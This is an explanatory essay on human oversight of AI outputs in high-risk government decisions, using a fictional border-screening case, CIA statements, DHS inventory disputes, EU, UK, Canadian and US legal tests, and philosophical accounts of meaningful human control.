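# Human oversight of AI outputs in high-risk government decisions: who decides risk, intent and intervention

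## How an AI output becomes a government decision

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen travellers, rank suspects, summarise intercepted messages and propose military targets. Many of these systems give a person an output (an alert, a score, a recommendation, a ranked list or a drafted report), and the person decides what to do about it. Officials defend the practice by saying that a human makes the final decision. Human oversight means the arrangements that are supposed to make this true. People mostly disagree about what the person has to know, what they must be able to do, and what authority they need.

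At a conference of Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, in Washington on 10 June 2025, Lakshmi Raman, chief AI officer of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), briefly made the case that people remain in charge when AI is used. In GovCIO Media's *CIA's Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*, Raman says that AI speeds up the processing, then asks who takes on the risk, who decides the intent, and who decides "whether to continue". In two other accounts, Raman says that people do these things, but the last item is different. It is "whether to intervene" in the excerpts that the moderator published as AWS's *AI security strategies from Amazon and the CIA* (2025), and FedScoop's *The most exciting AI trend for the CIA?* (2025) adds "if possible". GovCIO Media's account may be less reliable, since it also credits Raman with a remark about unpredictable AI answers that AWS attributes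 to Amazon's security chief, so "intervene" is probably correct. The words "if possible" matter because they allow that people may be unable to intervene when they need to.

Raman's remark combines three powers that different people can hold. The first is risk acceptance, an authorised person's decision to go ahead despite a possible harm. This differs from risk assessment, in which an analyst or a model estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The second is "deciding the intent", which can mean settling the purpose of an operation. Soldiers call this commander's intent, and it seems the likelier reading of Raman. The phrase can also mean concluding what somebody else, such as a traveller or a foreign army, means to do (attributed intent). The third is intervention, which covers refusing, changing, delaying or stopping an action that an output proposes or has already started.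 In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, overseers monitor a system, assess risks, decide and intervene. The framework treats "overseer" as a role, so one person may be both a system's user and its overseer.

### From database to detention

A fictional case shows who holds these powers. A border agency screens 40,000 air passengers a week for links to arms smuggling. One of them is an engineer on a work visa who repairs phone masts and has flown three times this year to a town near a conflict zone. The engineer has also twice phoned the front desk of the town's only hotel, a number that a suspected smuggler also phones.

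The agency's database combines airline bookings, visa files and call records from an intelligence service. It has no employment records, so the one fact that would explain the trips is missing before any software runs. The officials who negotiated the data-sharing agreement could have changed that, but they finished their work two years ago.

A model then converts each passenger's records into a few dozen numbers and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. The model counts the hotel's front desk as a "shared contact with suspect", and the engineer scores 83. The developers chose what to count. They or the agency's technical staff could change those choices for all passengers, but nobody on duty at the airport can change them for the engineer. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, writes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025)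 that before a person looks at a recommendation, a system has often already completed several automated steps, such as working out which data are relevant and what to infer from them.

The next step is to set the decision threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert. The agency's one analyst can read sixty files in a forty-hour week, so a manager has set the threshold at 80, which yields about sixty alerts. The other 39,940 passengers go through unexamined. If a smuggler scores 79, the analyst never learns of it. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026), a study built around a recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before adopting it, observes that "Why was the candidate rejected?" is a question about a whole process and not about an algorithm. Similarly, the score alone does not explain why the smuggler got through. *Losing the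 Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, claims without giving figures that early AI tools for military surveillance and reconnaissance narrowed the options people perceived before any review began. In the border case, the manager has affected more passengers than anyone else on the staff by basing the threshold on the analyst's working hours.

The analyst has forty minutes to review the engineer's file. It opens with a paragraph written by a language model, which describes the engineer's travel as "consistent with courier activity", a phrase that attributes intent. The analyst can open the call records, ring the number, dismiss the alert or escalate it.

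The value of this review depends on what the AI has already done. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that a narrow tool leaves the reviewer to add context the tool lacks and weigh its known weaknesses. General-purpose AI automates the reviewer's own analysis, and the paper concludes that agencies can automate this much only to the extent that they relax oversight. That seems slightly too strong, since properly checking a draft can still take less time than writing one. Intelligence agencies are moving toward using AI for drafting. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments without doing the analysts' thinking for them, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Ellis also said that the agency had used AI to generate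 an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further, describing the report as the work of AI with no human involvement.

In the border case, the analyst passes the file up, and the authorising official receives one page: a photograph, the score, the courier sentence and a recommendation to detain the engineer and cancel the visa. The page does not mention that there were only two calls. The official can refuse, ask for more, or order an interview instead of detention. The official accepts a risk of expelling an innocent person by signing, or of admitting a smuggler by refusing.

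Officials relied on filtered pages long before AI. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, defines intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses and the work of interpreting what those senses would have told them. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (2023) points out that high-stakes public decisions often come from a hierarchical team with delegated authority. *High-stakes team based public sector decision making and AI oversight* adds that theories of oversight have yet to deal fully with this, since they tend to picture one expert at one critical moment. AI changes what the official can find out by asking. An analyst can explain why the page omits the number of calls, but the official may have to ask the developers why a shared contact counts for so much.

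An official's signature on the final decision may not ensure human judgment in the steps before it. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that in military targeting, where a person also makes the final choice, AI agents that merge data and analyse intelligence can leave human judgment in that earlier work "ineffectual and vacuous". The argument is conceptual, not based on measurements, and it applies more strongly to some officials than others. An official who can call up the raw phone records and has an hour to read them still exercises real judgment, much more than one who has only the single page.

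Officers meet the engineer at the gate and find a company letter and a bag of cable testers. They may have authority to hold off and phone the official, or they may only have orders to detain the engineer. They are the last people who can easily stop the mistake. Once the removal flight has landed, undoing it takes a lawyer and several months.

Last, the agency stores the score, the page, the signature and the outcome. "Alert, detained, removed" may later enter the model's training data as a success, although nobody established that the engineer smuggled anything. Annett and Giordano want decision logs that an auditor can check, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) specifies that reviewers looking back over a system need a record of actions as well as predictions. Whoever designs the form also has power here, because if it has no field for reasons, a later reviewer cannot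 tell whether the decision took forty minutes of work or a four-second click.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop, in command

People usually describe human oversight with phrases about a loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human was an operator who had to prevent harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, someone who authorised consequential actions; and in machine learning, a person whose responses helped to train the model. People who use the phrase today may mean any of these.

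Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished three levels of human control over weapons. Most later writers follow these distinctions, which also apply to other decisions. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without human input. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) added "human in command", the ability to oversee a system's activity as a whole and to decide when and how to use it, or not to use it. The Commission also said that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Usage still varies. The Commission's "on the loop" includes intervention during the system's design, which Human Rights Watch's does not, and *Data Governance for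 Generative and Agentic AI* uses "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance, a position from which one "sees individual harm late".

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a cleaner test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the process halts, the person is a gate, and so in the loop. If it continues, the person is at most a switch, and so on the loop. The answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the process, so a claim that a system has "a human in the loop" is incomplete unless it names the decision. For example, the border official is a gate for the engineer's detention, but there was no gate for the sift that let 39,940 passengers through.

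These phrases give a person's position. They do not settle what the person can do from there, as a case of each shows.

- **In the loop.** From 2017 police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool, according to EDPS, which treats the case as automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other available evidence. That diagnosis is uncertain, since officers would also agree often with a tool that was usually right. The label fits equally well either way.
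- **On the loop.** The US Army's C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and its operator can veto the shot. Human Rights Watch cites an estimate that the operator has half a second to do so, and classes some weapons with a human on the loop as effectively out of the loop because the supervision is so limited.
- **Out of the loop.** A self-driving car brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct it. Yet a person who can adjust the braking thresholds beforehand, as Baum and Laux observe, shapes what the car will do in every emergency. Being absent from the moment of action is compatible with a good deal of control.
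- **In command.** When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, it set up an external advisory group. The group could consider the system as a whole, which is the in-command vantage point, but it had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

### What makes a decision high-risk

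A score of 83 from the same model could lead to a bag search or to expulsion, so the risk must come largely from what the state does with the output. US policy takes roughly this view. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) covers "high-impact" AI. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* quotes its definition as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, civil liberties, health, public safety or strategic assets. According to National Law Review, agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, ensure adequate human oversight and offer remedies or appeals to the people affected. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) similarly asks for more formal and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to put people's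 rights and freedoms at high risk, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere.

Five kinds of government decision stand out as high-risk, for somewhat different reasons. Lethal force is irreversible. Detention takes time from a person that no later ruling can return. Removal from a country makes it harder for a person to reach the courts that might correct the error. The target of surveillance may never learn of it, and it also captures everyone the target talks to. Escalation between states differs from the others because the harm depends on how a rival responds. A false warning can prompt a precaution that the rival reads as a threat, and people with no part in either decision are harmed. Annett and Giordano list escalation as a risk of the most autonomous of their five levels of military AI, but a wrong warning that leaders believe could start the same sequence even with a person approving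 every step.

The CIA presumably sorts its own uses in a similar way. In spring 2025, Raman said the agency understands "when it's important to have a human in the loop" (Vanderbilt University, 2025), which implies that it isn't important for some uses. Outsiders cannot see which uses those are.

### What secrecy changes

Suppose the border agency tells the engineer only that it has cancelled the visa on security grounds. The engineer has an innocent explanation but cannot know that it is needed. EDPS notes that even in ordinary administration, people may not know that an automated system has assessed them. Secrecy can make this the rule, and a right of appeal is of little use to people who cannot find out what to contest.

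The agency also loses information, because appeals are one of the main ways an organisation discovers its false alarms. Without an appeal, the engineer's file stays on record as a success, and the staff who rely on the tool have one less reason to doubt it.

Outside checks are also weaker for national security AI. The White House policy excludes national security systems from the US safeguards for high-impact AI, Federal Budget IQ reports. Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) exempts AI within the intelligence community and AI that forms part of a national security system. The public therefore learns about the CIA's use of AI largely from speeches. Ellis disclosed that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, and Defense One called the remarks a "rare public glimpse". Outsiders have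 neither a list of those projects nor the logs, so they cannot test Raman's assurance that people take the risks and make the decisions.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a smuggler who learned that shared phone contacts raise the score would change phones. But secrecy need not be the same for everyone. Brännström and colleagues define transparency as a relation between a system and a role, in which a system is transparent to someone to the extent that it can answer that person's legitimate questions. Under that definition, the agency could withhold the model's features from passengers but show them, along with the call records and the threshold, to an inspector with a security clearance. The inspector could then find out how many of the sixty weekly alerts produced results, if the agency had kept a record.

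## When the law treats a decision as made by a person

Some legal protections apply only when a machine has made the decision. If the border agency's model had cancelled the engineer's visa by itself, European data protection law would have forbidden it, national security exemptions aside, unless another law authorised the decision and supplied safeguards. But an official signed the order, so the agency can say that the model only advised. Lawmakers distinguish advising from deciding in different ways. In the United States, a dispute over border surveillance depends on two words in a White House memorandum.

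### Solely, meaningful, principal

The best-known test is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. Police work comes under a separate directive with a similar rule.

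In joint guidance in 2018, European data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, under which an organisation could keep a system outside the article by having one clerk click "approve" on every decision. The guidance calls for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

A harder problem arises when a person at one organisation decides by following another organisation's score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the figure to banks. A bank turned down an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, who then asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA argued that it had decided nothing, because the bank made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

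The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) lists the three conditions the court had to consider: there must be a decision about an individual, automated processing alone must have produced it, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Nobody disputed that software alone produced the score, or that refusing credit is a serious enough effect. The open question was whether a score is a "decision". The court held that it is when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court's evidence was that a poor score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", as quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*.

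The court also worried that applicants might get no explanation of the result. As the law firm TLT summarises the reasoning, if SCHUFA fell outside Article 22, it would not have to tell applicants how the scoring worked, and the bank could not tell them because it did not know. The border official who signs the engineer's page is in the same position as the bank. The ruling treats a step that no person took part in as the legal decision, even though a person acts later. The court did not specify how often a recipient must follow a score before "strongly" applies. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, notes that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

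The European Commission has since proposed moving away from that rule, which EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, calls "a prohibition with limited exceptions". The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the change no longer appeared in a draft of the member states' compromise text by spring 2026, but negotiations were still going on.

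The UK inherited Article 22 and rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not qualify. On paper, then, a token reviewer is no longer enough to make a decision count as human. The Act also relaxed the rules for solely automated decisions. Organisations may make most of them if they inform people, hear their side, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

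Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, hardly depends on whether a person or a system made the decision. It covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", including tools that only recommend, so adding a human reviewer does not exempt a department. The department fills in a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. A person must make the final decision at the two higher levels, while decisions at the two lower levels can go ahead without direct human involvement. The directive applies only to administrative decisions, roughly those that officials make under statutory powers and that affect someone's rights, privileges or interests. Much of the daily work of police and border officers may not qualify.

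The US test comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025), OMB's memorandum M-25-21, which defines high-impact AI by whether its output is "a principal basis" for a consequential decision or action. The word "a" allows for a decision to have more than one principal basis. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* argued that, under the same phrase in the memorandum's predecessor, an output need only be an important factor, not the predominant one.

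OMB says an agency can classify a use of AI as high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". But AI can also be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself, if its output is not a principal basis for the result. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including tracking people's physical location in law enforcement and preparing risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter the country. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official gives its chief AI officer written reasons.

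### The dispute over towers and addresses

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has often rebutted the presumption that an AI use is high-impact. Its January 2026 inventory listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and 46 more as presumed high-impact "but determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Many of the 46 belong to Customs and Border Protection (CBP) or Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). For most of them, DHS's reason was that the technology only supports a decision.

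One disputed tool is the Autonomous Surveillance Tower, an uncrewed camera tower. CBP says in a privacy analysis, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, that the tower can tell whether an object is a human, an animal or a vehicle "without operator intervention". It then sends operators an alert with a location and images. DHS says it does not treat the tower as high-impact because the system "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect".

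The other is ELITE, short for Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement, which Palantir built for ICE. It uses generative AI to pull information out of documents such as warrants and criminal records. According to Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, the inventory describes ELITE's purpose as finding accurate addresses and building "usable enforcement leads". The news site 404 Media obtained a user guide, and its article *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* reports that officers can also fill a map with potential deportation targets, open a dossier on each and see a "confidence score" for the address. DHS says that ELITE's outputs are "limited to normalized address data" (addresses in a standard format) and are not a principal basis for significant decisions.

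There is a reasonable case for DHS's position, since the White House requirements apply only to the AI functions in a system. If ELITE's AI only reads addresses out of documents, ordinary software may produce the map and officers may choose whom to arrest. An officer who receives a tower alert also receives a picture, and can usually see within seconds whether it shows a person or a cow without relying on the model's classification. The analyst had no such easy way to check the engineer's score of 83. DHS could add that any arrest must still be based on what officers find when they arrive.

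Emily Froude, a research analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, rejects this in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026). She argues that DHS relies on the myth that people can review an AI output without being influenced by it. On its own, that argument is too broad, because any tip or map influences the officer who reads it, and "principal" has to exclude some influences.

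Froude's objection to the tower is stronger, and it does not depend on psychology. Border officials cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. Even if the officers judged every encounter perfectly, the system would still have selected which encounters took place. Froude concludes that the tower's classification is the main basis for sending officers, and that even an encounter without an arrest can significantly affect a migrant's rights.

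Froude seems to have the better reading of the tower case, unless officers regularly dismiss alerts after looking at the pictures or have other good reasons for going. DHS could answer that a rancher's phone call also sends officers somewhere, and nobody thinks the rancher made the decision. But OMB's definition covers actions as well as decisions, and sending a patrol is an action. The call would also be a principal basis for that action, but it comes from a person rather than an AI.

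How OMB's test applies to ELITE depends more on facts that DHS has not published. The test depends on how the agency uses the tool's output, and the term "normalized address data" describes only the output's form. If officers already have a name and a removal order, the address just helps them find that person, though a wrong one still brings them to a stranger's door. But 404 Media reports that ICE uses ELITE to decide which neighbourhoods to raid. In that case, the addresses together help determine where officers go, and officers may encounter a fair number of people they were not looking for.

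The department's wording sometimes suggests that it has applied a different test. Hendrix quotes the inventory entry for a social media search tool, which says that its output "is not solely used for action or decision making". That would settle the question under the European test, but an output can be a principal basis for a decision without being the only one. This practice predates the current administration's memorandum. Just Security found that DHS had earlier cleared a border detection system because an agent reviews its output before making a decision. DHS at first presumed that all its immigration-related AI affected people's rights, but then withdrew that presumption in many cases.

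In August 2026 the government's personnel agency explained the phrase "principal basis" in more detail. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, calls the inquiry "functional, not formal". An agency should find out what actually supplied the justification for the decision. If an official examines the source documents and would reach the same result from them alone, the AI output generally isn't a principal basis. If officials in practice ratify outputs without that examination, the output is a principal basis, regardless of the written procedure. Kupor adds that a recorded reason that only restates the AI's reason for rejecting an applicant does not count as independent judgment.

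The guidance covers only hiring, and it gives the personnel agency's views, not OMB's official determinations. Oddly, this leaves rejected job applicants with a clearer version of the test than people stopped by a patrol in the desert. Applied to the tower, the guidance would usefully distinguish an officer who studies the picture and then decides to go, and so has supplied a reason, from one who drives out because the alert sounded and looks only on arrival.

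### Fifty alerts from 10,000 scenes

All of this concerns only alerts that somebody sees. The towers along one stretch of border might record 10,000 scenes in a night and raise 50 alerts. Officers could review all 50 carefully, with time to spare and full authority to dismiss them, and still never see the other 9,950 scenes.

Newer equipment may make this the normal arrangement. The contractor GDIT is offering a tower that recognises images on the spot, so it does not have to send full-quality video to human monitors, according to Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026). DHS plans to add AI upgrades to 148 existing towers this year and to install 50 new ones.

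The agency could truthfully say that a person reviews every alert, but the system sorted 10,000 scenes and people checked only the 50 it flagged, or half of one per cent. Suppose the model mistook people for deer in ten of the other scenes. By reviewing the alerts carefully, officers could remove every false alarm, but they would still miss all ten. They could also check a random sample of the rejected scenes, but a sample of 300 would have only about a one-in-four chance of including any of the ten. For a 95 per cent chance, they would need to check roughly 2,600.

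The legal tests give different answers for the scenes officers see and the scenes they don't.

| Test | The 50 scenes with alerts | The 9,950 without |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22: "solely" | A person decides, if the review is real | The machine decides, if doing nothing significantly affects someone |
| SCHUFA: "draws strongly" | The machine may decide, if officers follow almost every alert | The machine decides, on the same condition about effects |
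| UK: "no meaningful human involvement" | A person decides, if the review could change the result | The machine decides, on the same condition about effects |
| Canada: "assists or replaces" | Covered whoever decides, if an administrative decision is involved | Covered on the same condition, which is harder to meet |
| US: "a principal basis" | Disputed; the stronger reading covers sending a patrol | Arguably covered, if doing nothing has a significant effect |

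No human was involved in rejecting the unseen scenes, so the wording on human involvement is easy to apply to them. It is harder to say whether the rejections affected anyone. Most of the scenes show empty desert, with no person for data protection law to protect. A migrant whom the tower misses is not stopped, and is unlikely to complain of a significant effect. The UK's separate rules for police explicitly require an adverse effect. So the machine does the sorting, but under most of these tests its rejections have no legal consequence in the border case.

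The answer depends on the system's purpose. Until recently, DHS's inventory included a Coast Guard tool for detecting people in distress in the water. If a crew relies on such a tool to search an area and it misses a drowning swimmer, the missing alert is far more serious than a false one. Under the European and UK tests, the machine could then count as having made the decision, because no person took part in passing over the swimmer, who could die as a result. The agency might still argue that failing to notice someone is not a "decision" about them. The SCHUFA ruling makes that argument harder, because the court treated a score as a decision on the basis of what followed from it, and here the crew acts on the absence of an alert every time.

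OMB comes closest to describing the problem. It says AI can create risk when an application "silently declines to take an action", even if nobody notices that a decision took place. But this appears in its explanation of risk, not its definition of high-impact AI, so it does not settle whether such an application is high-impact. Kupor similarly writes that when software checks hiring files for errors, the absence of a flag may not replace an official's required certification. Border officers, however, have no duty to certify that an unseen scene is empty, and it is hard to see how they could have one without watching the footage.

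The European and UK rules concern a decision about a particular person. The manager who set the border agency's threshold at 80 decided about a class of cases without knowing who would be in it. An agency might argue, with some justification, that people did decide about the 9,950 because somebody chose the threshold, but nobody considered them individually, just as nobody considered the smuggler who scored 79 before they were let through.

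How the law would treat the 50 cases is also less settled than it looks. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the important fact is how closely officers follow the alerts. If they act on 48 of 50, the pattern resembles the banks', but they may do so because 48 pictures plainly show a person. A careful officer with a good tool and a careless officer could both agree with the alerts that often. The court did not have to distinguish between them, because banks cannot check a borrower's future repayments the way officers can check a picture. A court applying the ruling to the tower would probably need to ask what the officers examined as well as how often they agreed.

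### What a nominal reviewer is worth

An agency gains a good deal by persuading its regulator that a person decides. M-25-21 requires testing, an impact assessment, an independent review of that assessment, monitoring, operator training and appeals for every high-impact system. An agency that had not met these requirements by 3 April 2026 had to stop using the system or obtain a waiver. None of these requirements applies if the agency determines, and explains in writing, that the system's output is not a principal basis for the decision.

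The effect on public records was visible when DHS updated its AI inventory in July. CBP changed a mobile identity tool for travellers from high-impact to "determined not", gave no justification in the inventory, and erased its earlier risk-management entries, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). OMB tells agencies to publish a summary of each such determination with its justification, as far as the law allows. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that when DHS decides a system is lower risk, "the file gets thinner". The update also moved one airport screening tool into the high-impact category.

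Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, describe the same incentive in Europe. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. They argue that this exclusion encouraged organisations to say a system had a "human in the loop" without saying what the human did. They also expect most AI systems to fall outside the GDPR's test for decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which would leave the public knowing little about those systems.

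The exemption has some justification. Without one, an agency might have to run a full impact assessment on every search engine and translation aid its officers use, leaving assessment staff less time for the dangerous tools. The exemption also rewards agencies that pay for real review, but it rewards nominal review equally. An agency can describe either forty minutes with a file or a four-second click as human review. Since the agency also makes the determination, it has little reason to find out which kind of review it has.

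Kupor's guidance would have officials cite the material they relied on and record their own conclusion, which would at least give an auditor something to check. EDPS proposes that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume the decision is automated and design its oversight as if the system acted alone. EDPS offers this as practical advice, not as a reading of the law. A legal version of the presumption would require the agency to prove that a person made the decision, which is sensible because the agency holds the logs and the person it detained has no copy.

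Canada's directive still applies to a tool after a department adds a human reviewer, which removes most of the incentive to add one just to avoid the rules. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act likewise requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Canadian departments are instead tempted to answer the impact questionnaire in a way that puts the system at level two rather than level three.

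## What makes human oversight meaningful

The word "meaningful", which UK data protection law leaves undefined, came into this field from an argument about weapons. In 2013 the British government told Parliament that its weapons would always operate under human control. The campaign group Article 36 asked what this control would consist of and called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

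Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for Article 36 in 2016, used two cases to explain what makes human control "meaningful". Hardly anyone accepts a machine that applies force with no human control at all. But a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, doesn't really control the attack either. Roff and Moyes wanted predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to act in time, and someone to hold to account.

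The phrase "meaningful human control" spread through the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, probably helped by its vagueness, because governments that disagreed about what to ban could all support it. That vagueness also made the phrase less useful to anyone who had to check whether a particular arrangement gave humans such control.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They count the people and the organisation as part of the system, along with the software. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. A rough check is to change the reasons and see whether the result changes. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing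 or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be able to see that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The fictional border agency does badly on tracking from the start because its database has no employment records. The engineer's job repairing phone masts is a strong reason not to detain them, but they get the same score as an arms courier with the same travel history. An analyst can correct this by calling the engineer's employer. The agency's system then responds to the right reason, but only for passengers whose analyst happens to call.

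Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. They extended these two conditions from individuals to chains of people and machines. Neither condition requires a person to approve each case. A well-designed system could therefore meet both without constant supervision, and having a soldier press the button doesn't guarantee that they are met.

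Requiring a system to track human reasons is better than counting the people in the loop, but it leaves open whose reasons the system should track. The manager set the threshold at 80 because one analyst can read only sixty files a week, and the agency's system tracks that reason perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean the relevant moral reasons, but an agency defending its own programme will have its own view of which ones are relevant.

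### What the overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, examine the overseer rather than the whole system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and work out what must be true of a person who can reliably do that. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. An overseer is effective if and only if they have all four of the following:

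- *Causal power*: they can establish "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world". For the border official, this means that refusing to sign keeps the engineer out of detention. A broken stop button, or an objection that the organisation ignores by default, is only a "pseudo-option". An option that is merely costly, such as halting a whole production line, still counts.
- *Epistemic access*: they have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They need to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how they could intervene and what would follow, though their knowledge need not be perfect.
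- *Self-control*: they can decide on any course of action open to them and follow through with it. Someone severely short of sleep may lack this. So may someone whose task is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.
- *Fitting intentions*: their intentions suit the role. They want to reduce risk, while giving other people's interests appropriate weight.

Sterz and colleagues require causal power, epistemic access and self-control for moral responsibility as well as for effective oversight. They summarise the account in a formula in which effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

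This account depends heavily on what counts as "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues acknowledge this and defend it on the grounds that someone watching a factory robot needs different knowledge and powers from someone checking university admissions. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. That is reasonable in philosophy, but the border agency still has to decide whether forty minutes per file is enough, and a court may someday have to as well.

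Oversight can also miss errors in cases that the overseer never sees. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight. One that helps is a tool that selects which outputs a person should review, such as a hiring tool that sets aside applicants whom the AI has obviously evaluated fairly, leaving fewer for the overseer. The border agency's threshold also selects cases, and it gives the analyst time to learn a good deal about the engineer by removing all access to the other 39,940 passengers. Whether the analyst has enough epistemic access therefore depends on whether the job is to check alerts or to catch smugglers.

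*Keeping an Eye on AI* builds on these conditions by dividing them into narrower questions. To monitor a system, overseers must have information available, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need capability and a feasible intervention. Capability depends on the overseer's permission, skill, willingness and correct understanding of the situation and, in a team, on coordination. Feasibility depends on whether the intervention is available, whether it would address the risk at this point, and how much effort, money or disruption it would involve.

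The separation is useful because the remedies differ. If an official lacks permission to cancel a detention, the agency can grant it. But once the removal flight has landed, the official cannot prevent the removal, even with full permission to reinstate the engineer's visa. The agency would have to move the decision earlier, since giving the official more training or authority would not help.

The two accounts also measure effectiveness differently. Sterz and colleagues judge it by facts about the overseer, whereas *Keeping an Eye on AI* assesses whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe. They could disagree about a well-informed, well-meaning reviewer who makes decisions worse, as some reviewers in experiments do. Sterz and colleagues might reply that such a reviewer didn't know enough, but then an inspector would have to look at results to confirm that a reviewer meets their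 conditions. The border agency's results are unreliable because it records the removal of an innocent engineer as a success, so an inspector there would have to rely mainly on the conditions.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) treats fitting intentions as partly a matter of job design, not only of character. In four workshops, computer scientists and psychologists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had twenty minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about fifteen seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants wanted to know exactly what their responsibilities were, to understand how the AI reached its decisions, to talk to other overseers, and to contribute something meaningful.

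The workshops suggest that even a conscientious reviewer may gradually stop trying if they spend all week confirming outputs and see no sign that it makes a difference. However, grading tests is very different from signing detention orders, and the workshops were designed to find out what overseers need, not whether their decisions improved.

### Counting the answers that matter

Applying any of these accounts takes judgment. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a method closer to calculation. It uses a concept from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. The concept is the oracle machine, a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. In the paper's model, the program is the AI system together with its workflow, and the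 human is the oracle.

Each answer the human could give can send the program down a different path, so the possible runs form a tree. A question to the human is a "real query" if the tree forks at that point and at least two different final outputs are still possible. This rules out questions whose answers the program ignores, and forks whose branches all lead to the same output. The human can also answer any question with a stop signal, which ends the run with no output and does not count as one of the possible outputs.

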